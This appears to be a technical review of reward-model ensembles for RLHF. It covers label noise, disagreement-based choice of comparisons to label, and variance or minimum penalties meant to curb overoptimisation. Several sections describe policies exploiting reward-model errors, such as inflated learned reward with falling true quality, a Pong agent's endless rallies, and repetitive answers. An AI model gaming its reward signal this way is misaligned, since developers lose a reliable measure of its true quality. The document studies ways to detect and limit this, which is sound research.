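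In some datasets, the labels don't show which of two kinds of answer is better, because annotators never compare one kind with the other. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of annotators who compare answers that use web search only with one another, and answers from memory only with one another. Adding ten points to the reward of every answer that uses search would leave the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. The reward model's preference between the two kinds must therefore come from something other than the labels, and members that start from the same network could easily end up with the same preference.

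### Random flips and biased labels

Using different pretrained networks does not correct a bias in the labels. Suppose two answers are equally good, but 60% of annotators choose the longer one because it looks more thorough. A Bradley-Terry model will learn a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of the longer answer. After 100 labels, the standard error of that gap is 0.20, so the correct gap of zero is about two standard errors away. After 10,000 labels, the standard error is 0.02 and zero is 20 standard errors away, so the additional data have made the ensemble more certain of the wrong answer.

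Random label flips shrink the gap between the rewards learned for two answers, but the better answer still scores higher as long as fewer than half the labels flip. With more labels, the members converge on the correct order.

Bootstrapping cannot reveal annotators' preference for longer answers, because every large resample contains nearly the same 60–40 split. A second label for each comparison cannot reveal it either, if the second annotator comes from the same population. Two annotators who each choose the longer answer 60% of the time will agree exactly as often as the model predicts. Pairs of labels measure errors in predicting what annotators choose, and the model predicts this correctly here.

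Developers can sometimes turn a bias into noise. If annotators tend to favour the second response on the screen, showing the responses in random order means each one benefits equally often. This shrinks the reward gaps but favours neither response. Developers can't randomise length in the same way because it is part of the response. They could instead compare answers of similar length, or ask experts to check whether the extra text is useful.

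Whether a preference for length is an error depends on what the reward is supposed to measure. If users like longer answers, a reward model that favors length predicts their preferences correctly. It becomes wrong if developers use it to measure accuracy, or if the policy produces answers far longer than those annotators saw.

Members can share an error even when the labels are unbiased if they all use the wrong formula. In the earlier example with three outputs and 25% of labels flipped, Bradley-Terry members converge on 0.82 for a pair where the true figure is 0.75. Neither different pretraining nor more labels would make them disagree about that pair. They would disagree if some of them used a model of choice that allowed for the flips, because those members would predict about 0.75.

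### Where a larger ensemble converges

Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider a developer who averages the rewards of K members and finds the exact policy that maximises this average minus the KL penalty. They assume that all rewards are bounded and that each member is an independent draw from the same distribution of training runs. Let r̄ be the average reward over all possible training runs. They prove that as K grows, the policy's true quality approaches that of a policy trained on r̄, and the expected difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K. If r̄ equals the true reward, the ensemble's policy therefore approaches the best one possible under that KL penalty.

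The proof has two steps. The first shows that similar rewards lead to policies of similar quality. For any two reward functions, the difference in true quality between their policies is at most

C × (standard deviation of the true reward) × (root-mean-square difference between the two functions),

where both measurements are over outputs from the starting model. The second step is the usual result for averages. The root-mean-square difference between r̄ and the average of K independent members shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so four times as many members halve the bound.

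The constant C can be as large as e^(2B/τ)/τ, where B is the largest absolute reward. For rewards between −2 and 2 and τ = 0.5, that is about 6,000. C can be this large because an output that the starting model rarely produces barely affects the root-mean-square difference, but training can make that output common. The theorem therefore helps show where the policy ends up, but a developer can't use it to decide whether five members are enough.

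Independent members can still share errors, which then appear in their average. Once the developer has fixed the pretrained network and the labels, members trained with different seeds are independent draws. Their average over all seeds, r̄, contains every error that comes from that network, those labels and the Bradley-Terry formula. In the earlier calculation, this shared error left a variance of ρv. Averaging removes the variation between seeds, so the policy converges on the policy that suits r̄, whether or not r̄ is right.

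For example, suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a short answer or a long one, and the short one's true reward is 0.5 points higher. The members overrate the long answer by one point on average, so r̄ is 0.5 points higher for the long answer. With τ = 0.5, the best policy would give the short answer 73% of the time. As the ensemble grows, its policy instead converges to giving the long answer 73% of the time.

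Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer this to explain the "herding" that Eisenstein and colleagues observed, but ran no experiments with ensembles. The evidence that real ensembles behave this way therefore still comes mainly from the 2023 study.

### Can developers make the members more different?

It is easy to increase disagreement without improving the ensemble. One ensemble in the earlier table has five members whose errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Adding independent noise with a variance of 1 to each member's rewards lowers the correlation between their errors to 0.45 and raises their disagreement from 0.08 to 0.88. But it also doubles the variance of each member's error and raises the variance of the average error from 0.92 to 1.12.

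*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a study of combining language models' predictions, therefore defines diversity as weakly correlated errors and warns that a wider spread does not by itself make a group more accurate. It cites forecasting data in which groups with more widely spread estimates had larger collective errors. Lower correlation also helps only if the members stay about as accurate, as the example with random numbers shows.

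A more promising approach is to separate the members earlier in training, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, but this takes a lot of compute because each member needs its own pretraining. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used small language models to test a version that needs less compute, in which members share the first part of pretraining and then continue separately. Disagreement fell along a regular curve as the members shared more training. Ensembles of low-rank adapters separate only after pretraining, so the researchers expect them to be much less diverse.

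That may explain why adapters did only slightly better than separate heads in the 2024 experiments by Zhang and colleagues. On MT-Bench, a test of conversations with several turns, the policy trained with adapters scored 4.35 ± 0.12 and the one trained with heads scored 4.20 ± 0.10. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

Larger models may help somewhat. In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' comparison of Qwen models, a tenfold increase in size reduced disagreement by about 24% and the error left after averaging by about 47%, so disagreement made up a larger share of the total error. However, these were language models predicting text, whereas reward models also share the errors in their preference labels.

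Developers could also combine models from different companies. The reward models in Christian and colleagues' study would at least have disagreed about "Love" and "Freedom". But different companies' models can still make the same mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) added a checker from the Gemma family to a system of Qwen models in the hope that it would make different errors, but this did not reduce shared errors. Of all pairs of different models, the larger Qwen judge and the Gemma judge had the most similar errors, more similar than those of the larger Qwen judge and a smaller Qwen model.

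The study also tested six arrangements of several models, each as a replacement for one of two single judges. The gain was largest (10 percentage points) for the arrangement whose errors least resembled those of the judge it replaced, and smallest (3 points) for the one whose errors resembled them most. Six arrangements are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest choosing ensemble members by comparing their errors on examples with known answers, because models from different families can still make the same mistakes.

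## Does disagreement pick out the comparisons worth labelling?

Label noise matters more when developers choose comparisons to label than in most other uses of an uncertainty estimate, because a selection rule picks the most extreme cases of whatever it measures. Suppose a pool of unlabelled pairs includes 500 near-ties, to which a well-trained reward model gives preference probabilities between 0.49 and 0.51, and 500 unfamiliar pairs, whose predicted probabilities are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. If a developer labels the pairs closest to 0.5 first, about 95% of the first 500 labels will go to near-ties.

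The problem also persists from round to round. Labels for unfamiliar pairs tend to move the predictions for similar pairs towards 0 or 1, so the rule stops selecting them. Predictions for near-ties stay at 0.5 however many labels those pairs receive, so the rule keeps selecting pairs like them.

Disagreement should avoid this, because members that have learned a near-tie all predict about 0.5.

### Five rules on one example

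Suppose a prompt has six candidate outputs, A to F, and an ensemble has four members. Two members give their highest reward to A and two to B. The table shows the members' predictions for three of the possible comparisons. Vote entropy is the entropy of the members' votes, which record only which output each member prefers.

| Comparison | Each member's probability for the first output | Average | Variance | Mutual information | Vote entropy |
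|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.46, 0.49, 0.51, 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.69 |
| C and D | 0.30, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.035 | 0.075 | 0.56 |
| E and F | 0.65, 0.65, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.029 | 0.120 | 0 |

Choosing the pair whose average probability is closest to 0.5 selects A and B, a near-tie. Vote entropy selects the same pair because the members split two against two, even though their probabilities barely differ. Variance selects C and D.

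The pair with the highest mutual information is E and F, although every member predicts that E will win. A label for F would cut the combined weight of the two confident members from 50% to about 3%, and a label for E would raise it to 60%. Variance favours close comparisons more than mutual information does. For the same spread in reward gaps, variance is almost eight times as large when the average predicted probability is 0.5 as when it is 0.9, but mutual information is less than three times as large.

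The fifth rule, double Thompson sampling, starts from outputs instead of pairs. It picks a member at random and takes the output that member ranks first, then draws more members until one ranks a different output first. Here it would always compare A with B, because no member ranks C, D, E or F first. That makes sense if the aim is to find the best output, but it would be a poor choice for learning to predict preferences in general. Its weakness is that it can keep comparing two equally good outputs.

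Robotics work often measures disagreement by counting the ensemble members' votes. Shin and colleagues calculate it as v(1 − v), where v is the share of members that prefer the first clip. In their control tasks, choosing comparisons this way with an ensemble worked better than choosing them by mutual information. The rule would still have trouble with near-ties if the labels were noisy.

### Robots and Atari games

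Most later work builds on the method Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017. An agent practised a task while people compared pairs of clips of its behaviour. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and a comparison usually took three to five seconds. People could also call a tie, which became a target of 0.5, or skip a pair they could not judge.

The researchers trained an ensemble of three reward networks, each on its own bootstrap resample of the comparisons. They rescaled each network's rewards separately before averaging, and assumed in the loss that 10% of answers were random. To choose what to show people, they drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept those on which the three networks' predictions had the highest variance. With 700 labels, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in all the simulated robot tasks.

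Christiano and colleagues tested the selection rule by comparing it with random choice. They ran each robot task five times with 700 labels and each Atari game three times with about 5,500. Choosing by variance made performance worse in some tasks, and Gleave and Irving said it helped in around three quarters of them overall. Christiano and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation and said they would ideally choose queries by the expected value of the information in the answer.

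The timing of the labels also mattered. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies.

These tests of the selection rule involved no label noise, because the labels came from each task's true reward. The clip with the higher total always won, and equal totals counted as a tie. The assumption that 10% of answers are random was therefore wrong for these labels. The study used human labels elsewhere, but it did not compare variance with random choice on them.

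Later robotics work often has the same limitation. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained drones with an ensemble. They chose a third of the comparisons by counting how many members disagreed, a third at random, and the rest by pairing recent flights with earlier ones. Their synthetic labels always favoured the flight with the higher hand-written reward, which agreed with human judgements only 60.7% of the time.

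### Tests on human labels

Gleave and Irving (2022) did use human labels, and found no benefit from choosing comparisons by variance or any other rule they tested. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) used the same comparisons of Reddit summaries. They trained an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters. In each of 75 rounds, they used the ensemble to choose 320 comparisons from a pool of about 92,000, then retrained it.

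Selecting comparisons by mutual information alone again did no better than selecting them at random. Melo and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, because the rule scores each comparison as if it were the only one to be labelled. If half the members predict 0.05 and half predict 0.95 for ten almost identical comparisons, each comparison has a mutual information of 0.49 nats, and the ten scores add up to 4.9. But the labels can only show which half of the ensemble is right, so together they provide at most 0.69 nats. The first label provides 0.49 of that, and the other nine can add only 0.20 between them.

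In batches chosen by mutual information, only about 70% of the prompts were distinct. The pool made this repetition likely, since it had only about 14,000 distinct prompts, with between six and seven comparisons for each.

Melo and colleagues therefore added to the score a second term that is higher for prompts unlike those already chosen. This term measures how thinly the chosen prompts cover each part of the language model's embedding space, and the algorithm updates it after every choice within a batch. The combined rule needed 33% fewer labels than random choice to predict preferences equally well on Reddit summaries, and 68% fewer on news summaries, which were not in the pool. The reduction on Reddit summaries was about the same with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

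Both terms contributed, since removing either one made the results worse. When the researchers replaced mutual information with total uncertainty, which includes label noise, the method did much worse. This is the most direct evidence that separating ignorance from noise helps to choose comparisons, because the labels came from people and the rest of the method stayed the same. The study measured how well the reward model predicted held-out labels, but did not train a policy on it.

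Redundancy only partly explains the 2022 result. Gleave and Irving used their ensemble to choose one comparison at a time from 16 random candidates, which limits repetition much more than taking the top 320 from the whole pool. They also stopped at 4,096 labels, compared with about 24,000 in the later study.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tested several rules on the human labels in HH-RLHF, choosing 50 comparisons at a time. Choosing comparisons with predictions near 0.5 was slow at first but eventually did about as well as the paper's own method. This is surprising for such a noisy dataset, because near-ties should have taken up more of the budget as training went on. D-optimal design, which favours comparisons that cover new directions in the embedding space, started well but then improved little. The paper's own criterion has one term resembling each rule. As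 in the study by Melo and colleagues, combining coverage and uncertainty worked best.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared active and random versions of several methods on control tasks. The active version of the paper's own method matched or beat the other algorithms on most of 12 tasks with noise-free synthetic labels, but no method's active version beat its random version with crowdsourced human labels. Label noise is an obvious possible cause, but none of the methods predicted the human labels well, so their uncertainty estimates may have been poor for other reasons.

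### Simulated annotators that change their minds

Human labels limit researchers to pairs that someone has already compared. A simulated annotator can label any two outputs, including ones a model has just written, and researchers can make its answers noisy.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used a simulator, built on Google's Gemini Pro and trained on HH-RLHF, that drew each preference label at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities. Two labels for the same pair matched only 62% of the time on average, close to the 63% agreement between HH-RLHF's researchers and annotators. Labels would match at the same rate if every preference were split about 75–25.

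For each prompt, the much smaller Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, and one of four rules chose two of them to compare:

- random choice;
- Boltzmann exploration, which favours responses that a single reward model scores highly;
- the largest variance in predicted probability across an ensemble of ten small heads;
- double Thompson sampling with the same kind of ensemble.

The researchers then used each learned reward model to pick the best of 100 responses to each new prompt, and measured how often the simulator preferred that response to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling did best. It matched the result random choice achieved with 30,000 labels using about a tenth as many. Variance did very well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept gathering information about responses already known to be poor.

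The comparison with Boltzmann exploration is more informative than the one with random choice, because both Boltzmann exploration and double Thompson sampling concentrate on promising responses, which helps in a test of finding the best one. Only double Thompson sampling uses uncertainty, and it did much better. A more accurate average is unlikely to be the reason, since the ensemble and the single network predicted individual labels about equally well. The ensemble was, however, much better at predicting pairs of labels jointly.

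Uncertainty estimates can help even with a close comparison. In one example, the simulator preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. The reward model trained with Boltzmann exploration ended up favouring the wrong response. The ensemble also favoured it at times, but its interval still included probabilities above 0.5 for the better response, which the ensemble favoured by the end of training. However, the gain from correcting such a close comparison is small.

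These experiments updated only the reward model and kept Gemini Nano fixed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and the policy as labels arrived. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the prompts covered subjects including writing, coding and mathematics. The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, and the researchers selected the pair for which the probabilities predicted by an ensemble of 100 heads with randomised prior functions had the largest variance. A simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro again sampled the labels from Bradley-Terry probabilities.

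With fewer than 20,000 labels, this policy matched one trained by conventional RLHF on 200,000. Disagreement alone does not explain the tenfold reduction in labels, because the methods also differed in other ways. The conventional method collected labels only on the starting model's responses, then trained the reward model and the policy once each. The new method collected labels on the policy's latest responses and added a small constant to the training signal, which prevented the collapse that often occurs when such training runs for a long time.

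A fairer baseline used the same continuous updates and the same constant, but picked two of the 16 responses at random to compare. Choosing by variance still did better, though Asghari and colleagues do not report how many labels this alone saved. They project a 1,000-fold saving over conventional RLHF at a million labels by extending fitted curves well beyond the 200,000 training prompts in the experiment.

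The 2026 study did not test double Thompson sampling, so it does not overturn the 2024 ranking. Selecting by variance may also work better when the policy is improving. In the 2024 study, the candidates always came from the same weak model, so the rule could keep choosing poor responses. A policy that learns from each batch of labels produces fewer poor responses.

### Which prompts need an annotator?

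The methods described so far choose which comparison to label. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses disagreement to decide whether a prompt needs an outside label at all. If it doesn't, the ensemble labels a comparison itself.

For each prompt, the policy generates 20 responses, and each of 20 reward heads votes for the response it scores highest. The vote entropy is zero if all the heads agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between two responses. In one run that the researchers examined closely, the median entropy was 0.41, about the same as for a 17–3 split. The algorithm sorts the prompts in each batch of 128 by vote entropy and divides them where the two groups' averages differ most, after weighting for group size. Prompts above the dividing line get an outside label. For the smaller Llama model, this was about 46% of prompts on average.

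For prompts that get outside labels, the method takes the response that a randomly chosen head scores highest and pairs it with the response for which the heads disagree most about the reward gap between the two. For the remaining prompts, it chooses the pair on which the ensemble's average prediction is most confident and uses that prediction as the label. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the ensemble trains only on the outside ones.

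A filter meant to remove noisy comparisons drops any pair on which the heads' average entropy is above 0.6 nats. If the heads agree, it drops pairs with predicted probabilities between about 0.29 and 0.71.

Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with three other methods. Online DPO labels two ordinary responses to every prompt, and COPO adds a bonus for novel responses. SEA also uses an ensemble to choose pairs and supply some labels, but does not use disagreement to decide which prompts need an outside label. The table gives the number of outside labels and the final win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 model to compare responses with a fixed reference and corrects the score for length.

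| Policy | Online DPO | COPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 64,000; 12.9% | 64,000; 12.5% | 45,300; 14.2% | 31,500; 15.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 64,000; 8.8% | 64,000; 11.1% | 45,300; 11.5% | 27,300; 11.7% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 38,400; 40.5% | 38,400; 38.9% | 27,300; 44.4% | 18,300; 44.4% |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA and less than half as many as Online DPO. Its win rate was clearly higher than SEA's only for the Qwen model, and the results for the largest policy come from a single run. AERO also needed more computation than the simpler methods. Three runs of the smaller Llama model took about 160 GPU-hours with AERO, compared with 67 with Online DPO.

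To test whether disagreement was responsible, the researchers sent the same proportion of prompts for outside labels but chose them at random. AERO had a higher average win rate at every number of labels and did better overall in all three pairs of runs. The exact cutoff mattered much less, as always sending the 46% of prompts with the highest vote entropy gave almost the same final result. In a single run, sending only the top 15% reached a win rate of 66.2% against the starting model with 10,400 labels, while AERO reached about 64% with 27,000, so AERO could probably have used far fewer labels.

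Removing the noise filter made little difference. AERO with the filter had a small lead in the second half of training and used about 5.5% fewer comparisons. The experiment does not show whether such a filter would matter with human labels, because the outside labels had no noise. They came from a deterministic reward model, which always gives the same answer for the same pair, however close the two scores are.

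The filter must therefore have been removing comparisons the heads had not yet learned to predict. It dropped the most comparisons soon after the researchers switched it on, when the heads had trained on only about a thousand labels, and dropped far fewer later. With human annotators it would remove some real near-ties, but it could also discard unfamiliar pairs, which need labels, because every head predicts 0.5 for them by default.

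Vote entropy could also work less well with human labellers. Two excellent responses of equal quality can split the heads' votes evenly, as A and B did in the first table. A deterministic labeller always gives such a pair the same label, which the heads can learn. Human labels would stay close to 50–50, so similar prompts would keep going to annotators.

Because the outside reward model's labels are deterministic, any mismatch with them is an error by the ensemble. The researchers checked 6,381 comparisons that the ensemble had labelled itself, and 76.4% of its labels matched the outside model's. The other 23.6% were errors, even though the ensemble had low disagreement on these prompts and was relatively confident about these pairs.

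### Why did later methods do better than the 2022 ensemble?

One likely reason is that they had better comparisons to choose from. Gleave and Irving could use only existing pairs of summaries, whereas 16 new responses to a prompt make 120 possible pairs, and 100 responses make 4,950.

Random choice often selects pairs of near-identical responses, many of which would teach a reward model almost nothing. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral". Part of the benefit of choosing by disagreement may come from avoiding near-duplicates. A rule that picked two dissimilar responses might achieve some of that benefit without an ensemble.

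The newer ensembles were also better designed to disagree. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model. The 2024 ensemble and AERO instead pull each head towards its own random starting weights, and Asghari and colleagues add fixed random networks to theirs. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Melo and colleagues benefited from an ensemble without random priors once they had dealt with redundancy.

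The tasks were broader too. Randomly chosen pairs of Reddit summaries may be about equally informative, while general chat prompts range from subjects the reward model has already learned to ones that barely appear in its training data. AERO's results fit this explanation, since it sent 32% of prompts for outside labels on Reddit summaries and 46% on general instructions.

A less favourable explanation is that simulated annotators are easier to learn from than people. The simulators in the two Google studies were noisy, but their noise followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with one fixed reward for each response. They did not have different tastes, skim long answers or favour one side of the screen. The same simulator also judged the final responses, so a policy that learned its peculiarities would score well. AERO avoids this problem by using an external judge, but its training labels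 had no noise.

Random choice may also be a stronger baseline now. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared active selection with random choice for online DPO, using equal numbers of labels. It selected comparisons by the policy's uncertainty and the reward margin rather than ensemble disagreement, so it does not test these methods directly. But it points out that a strong model's own responses may already provide a rich set of comparisons, which would leave less for any selection rule to add.

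The best evidence with human labels therefore comes from a fixed pool of summaries, while the largest reductions in labelling come from simulated annotators and newly written responses. To test whether those reductions hold with human labels, researchers would need to draw pairs from the same set of a policy's new responses, half by ensemble disagreement and half at random, and have people compare the responses in each pair.

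## Does penalising disagreement protect training when labels are noisy?

In overoptimisation, a policy's learned reward keeps rising while its true quality falls. This should be worse when labels are noisy, because a reward model trained on wrong labels makes more mistakes that the policy can exploit. An ensemble can help if its members overrate different outputs, but how much depends on how developers combine the members' rewards.

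*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three rules for combining the members' rewards: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance, where the developer chooses λ. The table applies these rules to two answers to the same prompt, with five members and λ = 0.5.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' rewards | 5, 4, 4, 3, −1 | 2.5, 2.2, 2.0, 1.8, 1.5 |
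| Mean | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Minimum | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.8 | 1.94 |

The mean ranks A higher, but the two cautious rules rank B higher because one member gives A a very low reward. The cautious rules help if that member detects a real flaw in A that the others miss, but if it is wrong, they steer the policy away from the better answer.

Now suppose four members give a worthless answer 0 points and the fifth gives it 10. The mean is 2, so the policy can still gain by exploiting the faulty member. The minimum is 0. The variance is 16, so the variance rule gives −6, which is far too low but removes any incentive to produce the answer.

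Taking the minimum also penalises spread. If the members' errors are independent and Gaussian, the lowest of five rewards is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true reward, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. Adding members therefore lowers the expected minimum but barely changes the expected variance penalty. Developers need to remove the arbitrary constants from the members' rewards before applying either rule.

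### One formula for the three rules

In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues showed that a single formula leads to all three rules. Imagine an adversary who can change how much weight each member has, in order to make an output look as bad as possible. The adversary starts from equal weights and pays β times the KL divergence between the new weights and the equal ones. (This β is a cost, unlike the multiplier of the standard deviation in earlier sections.) If member k gives reward r_k and receives weight q_k, the adversary minimises

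Σ q_k r_k + β Σ q_k ln(K q_k).

The weights must sum to 1, so at the minimum the derivative with respect to every q_k has the same value. This makes q_k proportional to e^(−r_k/β), which gives low rewards more weight. Substituting these weights into the expression cancels the reward terms and leaves

−β ln E[e^(−r/β)],

where E is the average over members. If β is very large, changing the weights costs too much and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest reward and the formula gives the minimum. Between these extremes, it expands to

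μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

where μ is the mean, σ² is the variance and κ₃ measures how lopsided the distribution is. For a Gaussian distribution, every term after the variance is zero. The result is then exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

The rewards for answer A are far from Gaussian, since four are between 3 and 5 and the fifth is −1. The next table shows how this affects the result.

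| β | Full formula for A | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.76 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −1.40 |

At β = 0.5, the variance rule gives A a lower reward than any member does. The full formula can never go below the lowest member's reward, because it adds a non-negative term to a weighted average of the members' rewards.

The formula also assumes that the spread of the members' rewards reflects the developer's uncertainty about the true reward. Hahami and colleagues say that the variance term is useful only if it tracks this epistemic uncertainty. If label noise inflates the variance, the formula penalises the noise too. Afrin and Shihab's formulas imply that a variance penalty can also be largest where averaging has already removed most of the error, and that it misses exploits that every member rewards.

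For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the KL penalty strength, τ, which gives a default of λ = 1/(2τ). This default can be extremely large. Coste and colleagues got good results in reinforcement learning with τ = 0.01, where the default would be λ = 50, but they used λ values of 0.1 and 0.5. With λ = 50, a variance of only 0.1 would lower an output's score by five points. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for poor calibration, and they allow β to differ from τ.

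Developers can choose whether to penalise uncertainty. The same paper also derives an optimistic formula, β ln E[e^(r/β)], which raises the reward above the mean by σ²/(2β) when the distribution is Gaussian. A developer who only wanted the highest expected reward, and whose ensemble described the remaining uncertainty correctly, would use the mean. The practical argument for a penalty is that real ensembles are not that reliable, and that optimisation favours outputs whose reward the ensemble mean overestimates.

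### The 2023 experiments

Coste and colleagues tested the rules on language models that are very small by current standards. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and most of the reward models had 44 million. They measured true quality with a 7-billion-parameter reward model that other researchers had trained on human preferences.

The policy's starting model wrote two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the larger reward model labelled which was better. The researchers kept these labels in one version of the dataset and flipped 25% of them in the other to imitate disagreement between human annotators. They trained five ensemble members on identical labels for five epochs, varying only the seed.

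An ensemble was useful partly because the researchers couldn't tell in advance which single reward model to trust. The member with the highest loss on held-out labels did not lead to overoptimisation, while some members with lower losses did.

The first test was best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n answers and the ensemble picks the one with the highest combined reward. The selected answers' KL divergence from the starting model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 8.4 at n = 12,500, the largest n tested. With clean labels, none of the three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance rule) led to overoptimisation. With 25% of labels flipped, only the mean did.

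All three rules improved the final true reward over single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary. The paper's appendix also gives win rates, or how often an ensemble's final answer had a higher true reward than a single reward model's. The table gives the win rates for noisy labels, with λ = 0.5 for the variance rule.

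| Method and size of each member | Mean | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n selection, most of the benefit came from averaging. The variance penalty added less than half a percentage point for members with 44 million parameters, so overoptimisation under the mean cannot have done much harm there. In reinforcement learning, the penalty added about seven or eight points, though win rates varied by three or four points depending on which single model the researchers used for comparison.

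In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of quality. With noisy labels, the policies remained stable when the researchers extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, twenty times as strong, which made the final policy considerably worse. The results were similar when the researchers flipped 35% of the labels.

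In the sample answers, the variance penalty reduced repetition but didn't prevent a factual error. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model named the right one, then repeated many times that it was a major hub. The policy trained with the penalty gave a shorter answer with less repetition, but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is roughly 14 miles south.

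According to Hahami and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues later used larger reward models and found that taking the minimum could do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was too small or its members were too similar.

### Did the ensemble treat noise as ignorance?

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance between ensemble members during reinforcement learning. It started low with clean labels and much higher with noisy ones. When they trained on the mean reward, the variance almost tripled with clean labels and grew by a factor of about 2.5 with noisy ones. Under the variance rule with λ = 0.1, it grew by only about 20% with noisy labels.

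The slower growth in variance is weak evidence that the penalty worked as intended, because training directly rewarded the policy for keeping variance low. The higher true reward is better evidence.

The higher starting variance shows that seed-only disagreement responds to label noise. Some increase is justified because flipped labels contain less information, but as in the earlier bootstrapping example, this need not produce a larger spread in rewards when a Bradley-Terry ensemble doesn't model the flips. The members were also all trained on the same labels, so differences between samples of labels cannot explain the increase. One plausible cause is memorisation, since five epochs may have been long enough for each member to fit the wrong labels in its own way.

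Adding labels while keeping the flip rate at 25% would help separate the explanations, because only disagreement that reflects missing information should shrink. Coste and colleagues varied the number of noisy labels, but for those runs report the policy's final reward, not the variance.

The experiment also provides little evidence on whether an ensemble confuses near-ties with unfamiliar comparisons. The researchers mislabelled a fixed share of the whole dataset, without concentrating the errors on close or contested comparisons. If this raises the variance equally for every answer to a prompt, the penalty lowers all their scores by the same extra amount and the policy doesn't change. Human label noise is more uneven. If it adds 1 to the variance of a contested answer and nothing to that of a bland one, a penalty with λ = 0.5 lowers the contested answer's score by half a point relative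 to the bland one's.

### Using variance to strengthen the KL penalty

Debangshu Banerjee, Kintan Saha and Aditya Gopalan use the variance in another way in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. Their ensemble consists of ten heads on one frozen language model. Instead of subtracting the variance from the reward, they multiply the KL term by it. For each output, the training objective is

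r − σ² ln(π/π₀),

where r is the members' mean reward, σ² is their variance, and π and π₀ are the output's probabilities under the new policy and the starting model. The aim is to let the policy change a lot where the reward is reliable and keep it close to the starting model elsewhere.

This objective also makes uncertain outputs less likely. Suppose two outputs have equal rewards and equal starting probabilities, with variances of 1 and 4. The policy that maximises the objective gives them probabilities of about 0.74 and 0.26. Because the outputs' terms have different weights, their sum is no longer a true KL divergence, and the policy can reduce it by making the high-variance output rarer. The paper instead gives probabilities proportional to π₀e^(r/(βσ²)), which is correct only if every output has the same variance. Otherwise, adding a constant to all the rewards would change the policy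 this formula gives, but not the policy that maximises the objective.

Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with this objective and 80 with the ordinary one. They scored the copies with an 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3. Of the copies trained with the ordinary objective, 29% scored below the starting model, compared with 5% of those trained with this one. The average scores, 0.34 and 0.31, did not differ significantly.

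A stronger KL penalty could explain much of this. The ordinary objective gave the KL term a weight of 1, while the members' variance on benchmark answers had a median above 3. The new objective therefore probably held the policy closer to the starting model on most outputs, whether or not the variance identified the reward model's mistakes. Comparing the new objective with one that uses a uniform KL penalty of the same average strength would separate the two effects.

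### Penalising disagreement between annotators as well

The methods above penalise disagreement between models. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, also penalises disagreement between annotators. The method, called UARD, scores each action as

μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)),

where μ is the average estimated value of the action, σ_m is the ensemble's standard deviation and σ_h is the annotators'. With the settings in the paper, λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + σ_m + σ_h. If both standard deviations are 0.5, an action worth 4 points scores 2.

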